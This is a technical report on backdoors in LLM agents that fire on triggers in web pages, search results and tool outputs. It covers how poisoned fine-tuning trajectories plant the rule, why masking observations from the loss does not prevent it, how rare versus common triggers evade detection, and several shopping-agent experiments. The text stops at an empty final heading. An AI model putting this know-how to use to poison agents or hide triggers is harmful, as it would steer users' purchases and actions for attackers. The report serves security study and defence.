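# Backdoor triggers placed in web pages and tool outputs that agents observe

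## How an agent reads its environment, and what a backdoor in it is

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. It makes the model act as the attacker wants when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input, and the model behaves normally otherwise. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next one. The trigger can come from the agent's user, but it can also be in a web page, a search result, a file or the response of an API (an interface through which programs exchange data) that the agent opens while working on an innocent request.

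Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in 2017 for neural networks that recognise images. By 2023, several groups had planted backdoors in instruction-tuned language models (models trained further to follow written requests), with the trigger in the prompt. The first studies of agents with the trigger in the environment were *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) and *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024).

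### One shopping task, step by step

Both groups used online shopping as a test case. The task comes from *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022). They built a simulated store with about 1.18 million real products, scraped the product texts from amazon.com, and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping requests. One request was for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

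The store has a search page, results pages, item pages, and detail pages with further description. On the search page the agent can only type a query. On the other pages it can only click buttons, and clicking "Buy" ends the task. The harness is the software that connects the model to the store. It shows the model its tools, executes its tool calls and returns the results. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model write a short "thought" in plain language before it acts, and many agents follow this pattern. A run on the sneaker request might then produce the following text.

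| Text | Origin |
|---|---|
| Rules of the task and list of permitted actions | Developer, through the harness |
| Request for the black-and-blue sneakers | User |
| Thought, then a search for waterproof sneakers | Model |
| Results page with product titles and prices | Outside: the store and its sellers |
| Thought, then a click on one title | Model |
| Item page with price, colours and sizes | Outside |
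| Thought, then a click on the colour | Model |
| Item page again, with the colour selected | Outside |
| Thought, then a click on "Buy" | Model |

The outside rows are observations, meaning any text the environment returns after an action. An observation returned by a tool the agent called is also a tool output. The full record, from request to purchase, is called a trajectory.

At every step the model receives the whole preceding text again, with the newest page at the end. Yang and colleagues write the loop as

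$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i).$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that the environment $O$ returns for it. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to possible next thoughts and actions. The model conditions on both the request and the observations. A seller's product title is therefore an input to the next action, just as the user's request is, although the seller and the user may want different things.

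### How trajectories become training data

Developers can get this behaviour from a strong model by prompting alone. For weaker models, they usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce the agent's side of example trajectories. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for producing such examples, and both of the 2024 backdoor studies drew on the resulting dataset, AgentInstruct.

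Zeng and colleagues took requests from existing task collections, had GPT-4 act as the agent with one worked example in its prompt, and kept the trajectories of successful runs. In the shopping task, 1,485 requests yielded 351 usable trajectories, averaging 3.68 turns each. All six tasks together yielded 1,866. A small model did better on familiar tasks after training on filtered trajectories, scoring 1.96 compared with 1.34 after training on unfiltered ones.

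A program scores each purchase in the store from 0 to 1. The score is the share of the user's conditions that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor for whether the product is of the right type. The sneaker request has four conditions (waterproof, soft sole, colour and price limit), so sneakers that meet three of them score 0.75, and the filter discards the run because it keeps only full scores here. Any product that meets the whole request gets a full score, even if it isn't the one the crowd worker had in mind. The filter therefore checks what the agent bought but not why it passed over the alternatives. If an agent always favoured one brand, its runs would pass whenever that brand sold a suitable shoe.

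For training, Zeng and colleagues stored each trajectory as a conversation that strictly alternates between two roles, user and model. The format has no separate role for the environment, so a results page full of sellers' text goes into the same user role as the shopper's request.

### Loss masking

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction: the lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, the higher the loss. In SFT on trajectories, developers normally add up this penalty only over the tokens that the agent itself wrote:

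$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}).$$

The sequence $y$ is the whole trajectory as tokens, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that hold the agent's thoughts, tool calls and answers. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies the same formula to 30,395 demonstrations of tool use. In the sneaker run, training corrects the model on its search query, clicks and purchase, but not on the product titles.

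A practical reason for leaving the titles out is that a model trained to predict tool outputs learns to make them up, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). It writes a plausible page or confirmation screen when it should call the tool and read the real one. The loss still falls smoothly, so the developer gets no warning.

A model can still use tokens that are left out of the loss. *TriPhysBench* (2026) distinguishes the loss mask, which determines where the model gets corrected, from the attention mask, which determines what earlier text it can use. Tool outputs are excluded from the loss but remain visible to the model. When the model learns to predict the click that follows the results page, the page is in its context, and training strengthens whatever connection between the page and the click improves the prediction.

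A token in an observation has no loss of its own, so it influences training only through later tokens that do. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, analyze the loss and find that the dominant influence runs along a short path to the agent's next action, while the path to the final answer passes through many intermediate turns and weakens along the way. They regard this as a defect because a model trained this way learns little about combining evidence from pages it read long ago. But an attacker who wants a signal on one page to change the next click needs only the short path.

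Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) question the masking convention in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 50,000 command-line trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens, and compared the usual mask with a version that also counted the loss on observations. The two versions performed about equally after SFT but differed after a later round of reinforcement learning (training by reward for solved tasks). The smaller model then solved 7.2% of benchmark tasks at the first attempt with observations counted and 5.6% without. With observations counted, the larger model did slightly worse at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when it had sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). None of these experiments involved a backdoor, but both versions keep what a backdoor in an agent requires, because the loss covers the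 agent's actions and the preceding page remains in the context.

### The backdoor in the shopping agent

Yang and colleagues gave their agent a preference for one sportswear brand. When a user asks for sneakers, the agent searches the whole store. If the results include sneakers of that brand, it buys a pair without considering whether another product suits the user better. Otherwise, it shops normally. The brand's appearance in the results is the trigger. It is called an observation trigger because it reaches the model in an observation rather than in the user's request. The biased purchase is the payload, the action that the backdoored agent takes when the trigger is present. This attack differs from indirect prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the page and an unaltered model may obey them, because a brand name contains no instructions.

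The preference comes from poisoned training examples. In such an example the request and the first $j$ steps are ordinary, the trigger appears in observation $o_j$, and the attacker's version of the thoughts and actions, $\widehat{ta}$, begins at step $j+1$. Fine-tuning then raises the probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{j} \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, h_i) \; \prod_{i=j+1}^{N} \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q, h_i),$$

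where $h_i$ is short for everything the agent has written and read before step $i$. For a single trajectory, the negative logarithm of this product is the masked loss from above. The attacker needs no special training method, only different examples in the mixture, and the clean examples beside them teach the model to go on shopping properly. Someone who supplies trajectories to a developer could insert such examples. So could someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to use, which is the situation that Wang and colleagues assume.

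The poison rate of a backdoor attack is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the payload, so it depends on which examples are counted in the total. Yang and colleagues added up to 50 poisoned shopping trajectories to AgentInstruct. Fifty trajectories are 12.5% of the shopping examples but 2.6% of the whole dataset. When the researchers mixed in about 3,800 general conversations, the same 50 trajectories made up 0.9% of the whole dataset.

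The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test runs containing the trigger in which the agent carries out the payload. If the brand appears in the results of 100 runs and the agent makes the biased purchase in 60, the ASR is 60%. Because only runs containing the trigger count, Yang and colleagues kept only test requests for which a normal search returns the brand. An agent without a backdoor may also choose that brand on its merits. Their two unpoisoned comparison models took the payload action in 9% and 7% of runs, so an ASR for this task should be compared with that baseline. The baseline depends on the payload. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the payload was to buy one specific product that the attacker had listed, and the models without a backdoor never did so.

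The ASR also doesn't measure whether the user got what they asked for. An agent can carry out the payload and still deliver shoes that fit the request, or it can fail at both, so the two groups measured ordinary task performance separately.

The false-trigger rate is the share of runs without the trigger in which the agent carries out the payload anyway. A high rate would expose the backdoor in routine testing. Wang and colleagues found no false triggers in any of their clean tests. Yang and colleagues tested a variant of the attack in which the trigger is the word "sneakers" in the request. The backdoored models bought the favoured brand in one or two of 200 shopping requests that did not contain the word. All of these cases concerned "shoes", which is close in meaning, so the models had evidently learned something broader than the exact word.

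The shopping example is a poor test of the false-trigger rate because its trigger is the brand appearing in the search results. An agent can hardly buy a brand that its search did not return, so the rate stays near zero almost by construction. The rate is more informative when the agent could carry out the payload on any page. For example, if the trigger were a phrase in a product description and the payload were buying the most expensive item, a tester could count how often the agent bought that item when the phrase was absent, and compare that with a clean agent.

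### Query, observation and thought

Yang and colleagues divide agent backdoor attacks into three forms. In a query attack, the user's request contains the trigger. For example, the shopper asks for sneakers, and the agent adds the favoured brand to its first search. In an observation attack, the request has no trigger, but something the environment returns does, as in the case above. A thought attack alters the intermediate steps and leaves the final result correct. Their example is an agent that translates a text correctly but always uses one particular translation tool, whose operator could then read the text.

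The three terms are not quite parallel, because "query" and "observation" refer to where the trigger is, while "thought" refers to where the damage occurs. Wang and colleagues divide attacks only by where the trigger is placed. In active attacks the attacker types it into the agent's input, and in passive attacks the attacker leaves it in the environment. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* and give a particular file in a directory as an example of a trigger in the environment.

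This report covers the second form, the observation attack. It differs from a query attack in where the trigger appears and in timing. The agent has to read something before the backdoor can fire, so its first action is always normal. In older attacks on language models, the attacker usually set off the backdoor by typing a secret trigger. In a shopping agent with the brand preference, an ordinary customer can set it off by asking for sneakers, without knowing that the results page contains a trigger.

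## Why control of a web page is enough to fire the backdoor

If a backdoor depends only on text in the agent's observations, anyone who can put that text where the agent loads it can set off the backdoor.

### The backdoored policy

Researchers call the distribution $\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i})$, from which the shopping agent drew its thoughts and actions, the agent's policy. Let $T(o_{<i})$ equal 1 if the trigger appears in any observation before step $i$, and 0 if it does not. An observation-triggered policy is then

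$$\pi_{\theta'}(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}) & \text{if } T(o_{<i}) = 1,\\ \pi^{*}(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}) & \text{if } T(o_{<i}) = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the model's parameters after the attack, $\pi^{*}$ is the normal policy and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the attacker's. The two cases come from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which includes the user's instructions in the observation, so its version also covers a trigger that the user types. In the version above, $T$ depends only on what the environment returns.

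The trigger can include other conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a general formula in which $T$ may depend on the user's input, the environment, stored memory and the state of the harness. A backdoor could, for example, require both a phrase on a page and a particular tool. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studies backdoors that stay inactive until the user compresses the model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. A page containing the trigger would then affect only people who run the compressed version.

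No trained model switches as cleanly as the formula suggests. Liu and Yan require only a large shift in probability. If $\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}$ is the set of actions that count as the payload, their condition amounts to

$$\Pr[\text{action} \in \mathcal{A}^{\dagger} \mid \text{trigger present}] \gg \Pr[\text{action} \in \mathcal{A}^{\dagger} \mid \text{trigger absent}].$$

The ASR estimates the left side and the false-trigger rate estimates the right.

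To see what a page's author controls, hold everything else fixed. Let $c$ be the request together with all the agent's steps and observations up to the moment it opens the page. Let $o$ be the page without the trigger and $o^{+}$ the same page with it. The author's influence on the next action is

$$\Delta(c) = \Pr[\text{action} \in \mathcal{A}^{\dagger} \mid c, o^{+}] - \Pr[\text{action} \in \mathcal{A}^{\dagger} \mid c, o].$$

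Averaged over the runs that reach the page, this difference is roughly the ASR minus the false-trigger rate. The author doesn't need to see $c$, because the harness already holds the request and the history and adds the page when the agent opens it. The page stays in the model's context, so $T$ remains 1 for the rest of the run, and the payload can come several steps later. For example, an agent can see the trigger on a results page and carry out the payload on an item page with a "Buy" button.

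All of this assumes that the backdoor works for many different values of $c$, which isn't guaranteed. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) planted backdoors in coding agents and found that the attack success rate could drop sharply on tasks unlike those in the training data.

### Masked observations still affect the next action

A model can learn a trigger in an observation despite the loss mask, because it still sees the page when it learns its next action. The mask only excludes the tokens in a tool output from the loss. As *What Broke & Why* explains, the model did not write those tokens, so rewarding or penalising it for them makes no sense.

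A toy model with two parameters shows the mechanism. Suppose the agent has just read a page and must choose between a normal action and the payload. Let $x = 1$ if the page contains the trigger and $x = 0$ otherwise. Let $y = 1$ if the training example shows the payload and $y = 0$ if it shows the normal action. The model's probability of choosing the payload is

$$p = \sigma(b + wx),$$

where the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $b$ is the general tendency to choose the payload, and $w$ is the effect of the trigger. The loss covers only the action:

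$$L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x.$$

Training moves each parameter opposite to the sign of its derivative. In a poisoned example, $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so both derivatives are negative, and $b$ and $w$ rise. In a clean example, $x$ and $y$ are both 0, so $b$ falls and $w$ doesn't change. After enough examples of both kinds, $b$ is low and $w$ is high enough to outweigh it. The model then chooses the payload when the trigger is present and the normal action when it is absent.

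The mask removes the prediction of $x$ from the loss, but $x$ still appears in the derivative with respect to $w$. The same principle applies to a real model, which has billions of parameters and in which the trigger reaches the action through the attention mechanism. Syros and colleagues excluded every observation from the loss, including those with the trigger, and the ASR still reached 96.2%.

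The toy model also shows how false triggers can arise. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger only in one kind of tool output, such as file listings. Add a second feature, with $z = 1$ for a file listing and $z = 0$ otherwise:

$$p = \sigma(b + wx + vz).$$

If most file listings in the training data come from poisoned examples, training raises both $v$ and $w$. The model may then carry out the payload after reading an ordinary listing. Syros and colleagues suspected that something like this happens in real models, so they matched each poisoned example with a counterfactual example, a copy without the trigger or the payload. In the toy model, this example has $z = 1$, $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, so training on it lowers $v$ and doesn't change $w$. They measured false-trigger rates in twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate. Eleven of the rates were zero. The twelfth was 5%, averaged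 over five code repositories, one of which had a rate of 25%.

Reinforcement learning on agent runs follows the same convention. *Selective Rollout* (2026) computes the loss from the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens, each conditioned on all the preceding text. The paper reports that without the mask, training becomes unstable when the environment returns unexpected text. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the mask, but it does not protect against a backdoor. To remove a page's influence, they would have to hide the page from the model when it chooses its next action, but a shopping agent, for example, needs to see the search results to do its task.

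### Planting and firing

This kind of attack requires planting the backdoor, by getting the rule into the model, and firing it, by getting the trigger into text that the agent reads. Matsuoka stresses that the rule and the trigger are separate. The trigger may do nothing to a model without the rule, which may stay inactive indefinitely if no trigger arrives. Different people can supply the rule and the trigger, months apart.

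Data suppliers and model publishers can plant a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues add a third kind of attacker, someone who controls a website or tool and can poison the runs that a developer records there for training. They assume the attacker knows that the developer will use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories, but may not know the developer's exact settings, clean data or deployment.

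| Party | Can it plant the backdoor? | Can it fire the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training trajectories | Yes, by including poisoned examples | Only through text that the agent later reads |
| Publisher of a model | Yes, before release | Only through text that the agent later reads |
| Owner of a website | Only if developers train on runs recorded there | Yes, when an agent loads a page |
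| Seller on a marketplace | Only if developers train on runs that include the listing | Yes, when the listing appears in an agent's results |
| Author of a public file or comment | Only if it enters the training data | Yes, when an agent opens it |

A trigger on a web page is useful to an attacker who publishes a backdoored model because it can reach the model after release. According to Syros and colleagues, a publisher gives up all control at release and cannot choose who uses the model, in which harness or on what machine. Liu and Yan add that the publisher cannot see users' requests, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or alter the model afterwards. These limits would rule out an attack that requires typing a trigger into the victim's agent, but the agent can still fetch a public page that contains one. Liu and Yan also note that a tool's output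 can deliver the trigger without the attacker knowing the user's prompt.

The publisher must still anticipate some features of the deployment. A payload that calls a tool works only if the agent has that tool. Liu and Yan consider this a mild requirement because many companies give their agents generic logging and reporting tools, but they acknowledge that binding the payload to one tool name limits the attack. The publisher can more easily find out the format in which pages and tool outputs reach the model. Syros and colleagues point out that an attacker can connect a locally hosted model to a commercial harness and see every prompt and tool result it sends.

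A person who only fires the backdoor needs much less access. In the passive attack of Wang and colleagues, the seller only lists a product and has no access to the agent. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes how someone who writes a comment on GitHub can include text that people don't see on the rendered page but that agents receive in the raw file. In each case, the person has to know the trigger and be able to write where an agent will read, but doesn't need access to the user's account, the prompt or the model's parameters.

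A person can also fire the backdoor without knowing who planted it. Matsuoka notes that someone else could later discover or obtain the trigger, and concludes that keeping it secret is not a lasting safeguard. The original attacker may have lost interest, or may have planned a payload that helps someone else. Even if a defender takes down the attacker's pages, anyone else who has the trigger could still fire the backdoor.

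Firing a backdoor does not guarantee harm. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a successful data theft: the agent can reach a secret, the trigger activates the backdoor, the agent has the authority to act, an outgoing channel is open, and the attacker can receive the data. A page can supply the trigger but cannot give the agent access to a file the harness blocks. In the shopping case, the payload is an ordinary purchase, so the agent already has the authority it needs.

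### Comparison with indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection also works through a web page, but it relies on instructions and needs no backdoor. The literature does not always distinguish the two attacks. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats agent backdoors as another name for indirect prompt injection. The word "trigger" adds to the confusion because, in work on prompt injection, it can also mean a string that makes an unaltered model more likely to obey the instructions that follow it.

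Suppose a seller wants shopping agents to buy a particular pair of sneakers regardless of what the customer asked for. For prompt injection, the seller only needs to be able to edit the product description. A backdoor works only if someone has already poisoned a model's training and the customer's agent runs on that model or a descendant of it. Poisoning the training is the main difficulty of the backdoor attack, and it limits the attack to those agents, whereas an injected instruction can work on any model inclined to obey it.

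An injected description has to tell the agent what to do, for example to ignore the other results and buy this pair. With a backdoor, the description needs only the trigger, which might be a brand name, because the payload is already in the model. This makes a backdoor less flexible than injected instructions, since the seller cannot change the action by editing the page.

When the agent opens the page, an unaltered model may treat the text as either information about the shoes or an instruction to follow. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) attributes this weakness to the lack of a strict separation between instructions and data in a prompt. The attack fails if the model treats the text as part of the description, or if its training makes it refuse. A backdoored model doesn't need an instruction, because fine-tuning has already made the payload the likely continuation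 after the trigger. A developer could therefore train a model to ignore instructions in web pages without removing the backdoor.

A filter that searches pages for instructions has the same difficulty. It can find the command addressed to the agent in the injected description, but the one with the trigger contains only a brand name or, at most, an odd string. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, observe that many defences look for explicit instruction patterns, and show how an attacker can avoid these patterns when steering a conversation. The plain version of their malicious search result asks the user for their internet provider and location. The reworded version says that network performance varies with provider and region, which is meant to have the same effect without making a request. How well actual filters work is a question for experiments.

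An injected instruction and a backdoor can leave the same tool call in the agent's log after the purchase, but Matsuoka points out that they call for different evidence and remedies. Once an investigator deletes an injected instruction, the same model will shop normally. Deleting a trigger from one page leaves the backdoor in the model, where the same trigger on another page can still activate it. An investigator could test for a backdoor by replaying the run with an unaltered model, which should respond much less strongly to a bare trigger, although it may still buy the brand on its merits.

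An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues used prompt injection during data collection to make a clean model produce poisoned examples. The page had to contain instructions at that stage, but once another model had learned the backdoor from those examples, the trigger alone was enough to fire it.

### Rare strings and common words

A backdoor triggered by a rare string stays inactive until someone puts the string where an agent will read it, because almost no ordinary page contains it. The attacker can therefore choose when and where the backdoor fires. A brand name or another common phrase already appears on ordinary pages, so nobody has to place it. Yang and colleagues argue that an attack with such a trigger can reach far more people, because ordinary users set off the backdoor unknowingly.

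A common trigger therefore suits a payload that benefits the attacker wherever it runs. A shoe company profits from every biased purchase, even when the trigger appears in a listing it had nothing to do with. An attacker has more reason to choose a rare trigger if the payload deletes files or sends private data to a server, because someone would probably notice if it fired on thousands of ordinary pages and trace it to the model.

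Earlier work on language models found the same trade-off. *BadNL* (2020), a study of text classifiers, reported that frequent words are hard to detect as triggers but often activate the backdoor in clean text that contains them. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) compared several triggers for a backdoor that weakens a model's safety behaviour. Short, uncommon strings worked well and rarely activated the backdoor on clean inputs, while one very common English word often activated it unintentionally. Long, unusual phrases avoided unwanted activation but could be less effective.

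*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) measured how often candidate words occur in real and synthetic conversations. One rare English word appeared in about 79 of every million conversation rounds in one collection, 42 in another, and practically none in a third. These figures come from chats, whereas an agent may read many long pages in one run, so its chance of meeting the word by accident could be much higher.

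Attackers can also use a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. Zhang and Pei required one to five terms from a professional field to appear together in the input, in any order. Each term looks natural in a question about the subject, but the combination is less common. False activations fell from 0.8–1.2% with one word to 0.2–0.3% with two. Users usually supplied the words in their own requests. The attacker's server could also put them in a search result, so that the model repeated them in its answer and the backdoor fired again on the next turn, even if the user's new message contained none of them.

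If a page contains the brand name and the agent makes the biased purchase, the backdoor has worked as trained, even if nobody placed the name there for that purpose. The run counts towards the ASR, and accidental firings like this are more frequent when the trigger is a common word. The false-trigger rate covers runs in which the backdoor fires without the trigger, which poor training makes more frequent.

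### How many runs one page can affect

The number of hijacked runs depends on more than the ASR. The agent must load the page, and the trigger must survive the conversion of the page into text for the model. If $N$ is the number of runs, $r$ the share that load the page, $s$ the share of those in which the trigger survives, and $a$ the ASR, the expected number of hijacked runs is

$$H = N\,r\,s\,a.$$

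Many browser agents receive a page's accessibility tree instead of its source code. The tree is a compact description of buttons, labels and text that browsers produce for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), more than 100 lines of source code for one form field become a few lines in the tree. A trigger in the code discarded during conversion never reaches the model. Many websites have incomplete accessibility information, so some agents combine the tree with screenshots. Where an attacker puts the text also matters, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes between page content, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page.

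Here is an invented example. Suppose users run a backdoored shopping agent one million times and 0.1% of the runs load a certain page. The trigger survives conversion in 80% of those runs. For the ASR, take the 78% that Yang and colleagues measured with 50 poisoned trajectories. The expected number of hijacked runs is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.80 \times 0.78 = 624.$$

At the 7–9% baseline from the same experiment, 56 to 72 of the 800 runs with the trigger would have ended in the same purchase anyway, so the backdoor would account for about 552 to 568 of the 624 purchases.

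The calculation assumes that everyone uses the backdoored model. If that model had only 1% of the market, the page would hijack about six runs per million across all agents. The 78% also comes from one small model, one task and one brand. Matsuoka warns against assuming that a probability measured in one experiment stays the same when the event is one step in a longer attack.

False triggers can outnumber the intended firings because they can occur in any run, while only a few runs load the page. With a false-trigger rate $f$, their expected number is

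$$F = N(1-rs)f.$$

In the example, 999,200 runs do not contain the trigger. A false-trigger rate of 0.1% would add about 999 unintended firings to the 624 intended ones.

| False-trigger rate | Unintended firings per million runs | Intended firings as a share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 1,998 | 24% |
| 5% | 49,960 | 1% |

Experiments have found rates similar to the two highest in the table. Zhang and Pei found 0.2–0.3% with two trigger words, and Syros and colleagues' worst average result was 5%. Their tasks were different from online shopping, so the table shows only what rates of this size would mean in the invented case. Each unintended firing gives a user or developer another chance to notice the payload. If fewer agents visit the targeted page, the attacker needs an even lower false-trigger rate to keep accidental firings from outnumbering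 successful attacks.

Small tests can miss a low false-trigger rate. Wang and colleagues found no false triggers, but they reserved only a tenth of each task's data for testing, or about 35 shopping tasks. A backdoor with a false-trigger rate of 0.1% would show no false triggers in 35 independent runs about 97% of the time. A tester would need roughly 3,000 clean runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared.

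## Controlled experiments with one trigger in a page or search result

The first two studies of observation triggers, both from 2024, took their shopping data from the same dataset but reached different conclusions about how hard such a backdoor is to train. Yang and colleagues found that their agents made the biased purchase in at most 78% of test runs when the trigger was in the search results, and in up to 100% when it was in the user's request. Wang and colleagues reported rates of 91% to 100% for triggers in web pages. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what each group trained its agents to do.

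### How the two groups made their poisoned examples

Yang and colleagues trained a shopping agent to favour Adidas. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the 1,866 trajectories of AgentInstruct plus 5 to 50 poisoned ones. For the poisoned trajectories, they took some sneaker requests from the store's own collection and had GPT-3.5 write others on the same pattern. GPT-4 then acted as the agent, with an added instruction to favour Adidas. The researchers checked the output by hand and kept trajectories that showed the intended behaviour and, it seems, scored above 0.6 out of 1 in the store. Zeng and colleagues had required a full score when they built AgentInstruct, so a developer who rescored the data by that standard might have removed some of the poisoned trajectories.

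For comparison, the group trained the query attack, in which a request for sneakers makes the agent add "Adidas" to its first search and choose only from that brand's products. Each attack had its own 50 poisoned trajectories and 100 test requests.

Wang and colleagues altered trajectories from AgentInstruct. For the shopping task, they inserted an extra product into the search results and changed the agent's next actions to click on that product and buy it. In their example, the user wants a wireless earpiece for less than 130 dollars, and the agent buys the inserted product, priced at 10,000.

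Their second web task came from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites. The model reads the source code of a page and picks its next action from a list of options. The researchers added a useless button to the page and to the list, and trained the model to pick it. Clicking the button doesn't change the page, so the agent sees the button again and can get stuck clicking it repeatedly.

In a third task, the agent ran commands on a Linux machine. The trigger was a short phrase at the end of the user's instruction, and the payload was to download and run the attacker's program. This is a query attack, so only the two web tasks provide evidence about observation triggers. The paper's headline figure of "over 85%", however, covers all three tasks.

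The group tested three open models: ChatGLM3-6B (about six billion parameters) and two sizes of AgentLM (seven and thirteen billion). They trained each with two methods, AdaLoRA and QLoRA, that adjust a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones fixed. Yang and colleagues instead retrained all of their model's parameters.

### Success by number of poisoned examples

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of poisoned trajectories.

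| Poisoned trajectories | Share of shopping examples | Share of whole dataset | ASR, trigger in search results | ASR, trigger in request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two clean models) | 0% | 0% | 9% and 7% | 0% and 0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 48% | 51% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 49% | 73% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 1.6% | 50% | 83% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 2.1% | 78% | 100% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 78% | 100% |

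The two poison rates use the same numerator. AgentInstruct has 351 shopping trajectories among its 1,866, and the poisoned ones add to both totals, so for $n$ poisoned trajectories the rates are

$$\frac{n}{351+n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n}{1866+n}.$$

With $n = 50$, these are 50/401, or 12.5%, and 50/1,916, or 2.6%. A developer who inspects randomly chosen trajectories by hand will find one poisoned example in about 38 when drawing from the whole dataset, but one in eight when looking only at the shopping examples.

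Mixing in general conversations lowered the poisoned share of the whole dataset to 0.9% but left the poisoned share of shopping examples at 12.5%. The query attack still succeeded in 99% of test runs, so diluting the data with unrelated conversations offered almost no protection against a trigger in the request. The observation attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%. The backdoor's own contribution may have fallen by less than 14 points, because the clean model in this comparison scored 0%, whereas the earlier clean models scored 7% and 9%.

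With 100 test requests, an ASR near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the results for 10, 20 and 30 poisoned trajectories (48%, 49% and 50%) are indistinguishable. At ten trajectories, the observation trigger (48%) and the query trigger (51%) also do not clearly differ. The jump from 50% to 78% is too large to be explained by which requests the researchers happened to test, but it could still depend on which poisoned trajectories they added.

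An attack's success can depend heavily on which poisoned trajectories are used. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned a shopping agent, based on the newer model Qwen3-4B, with 200 clean trajectories and two poisoned ones. The trigger was again a request for sneakers, and the payload was to buy one particular 690-dollar pair. They repeated the experiment with 750 random pairs of poisoned trajectories, keeping everything else the same. The average ASR was 8.5% and the median was zero, but the best pair reached 84%. They then trained a small model to predict which pairs would work, and its three best suggestions reached 91%, 90% and 88%.

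This experiment used a query trigger and only two poisoned examples. With 40 or 50, the choice of examples should matter less, because the good and bad ones partly average out. The result still makes the low end of the table by Yang and colleagues hard to interpret, because they give only one ASR for each number of trajectories. Another set of five might have produced an ASR very different from 17%. Results from an arbitrary set can also understate the risk, since an attacker who can try many sets would use the best one.

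### Whether a trigger in an observation is harder to learn

With 50 poisoned trajectories, the rate of biased purchases was 22 percentage points lower with the observation trigger than with the query trigger. The difference in the backdoor's effect is larger, because clean models also made the biased purchase in 7% to 9% of the observation tests. The backdoor therefore added about 70 points in those tests, compared with 100 in the query tests.

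Yang and colleagues conclude that agents have more difficulty noticing and responding to a trigger hidden in an observation than to one in the request. This is plausible because the brand may appear in only one of many product titles on a results page, while a request for sneakers is short and names the product. But the conclusion mostly restates the result, and the experiment cannot confirm it because the two attacks differ in more than the trigger's position.

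The two attacks also have different payloads. In the query attack, the agent only needs to add one word to its first search. The results are then mainly Adidas products, so an agent that goes on shopping normally will probably buy one. In the observation attack, the agent has to search as usual, find an Adidas product among competing products and choose it even when another product fits better, although it learned from the clean shopping trajectories to pick the best match.

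The poisoned examples probably taught the query attack's rule more strictly than the observation attack's. For the query attack, GPT-4 was instructed that it must search for the brand. For the observation attack, it was instructed to consider giving priority to the brand's products and to buy ones that met the user's requirements. Examples written this way would show a preference that allows exceptions. The 22-point gap therefore reflects the trigger's position, the difficulty of the payload and the strictness of the examples. Isolating the effect of position would require moving only the trigger while keeping the purchase and the results page the same.

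A variant with more triggers supports this caution. The researchers extended the attack from sneakers to shirts, boots and other clothing, again with 50 poisoned trajectories. The query attack succeeded in 68% of runs and the observation attack in 61%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 tests per attack. The researchers attribute the lower rates to clean trajectories that mention similar goods but end with the purchase of another brand. In the toy model from the previous section, such an example has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so it lowers the weight $w$ that connects the trigger to the payload. Clean data will often contain such examples for a common trigger, but not for a rare string.

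### Effects on normal work

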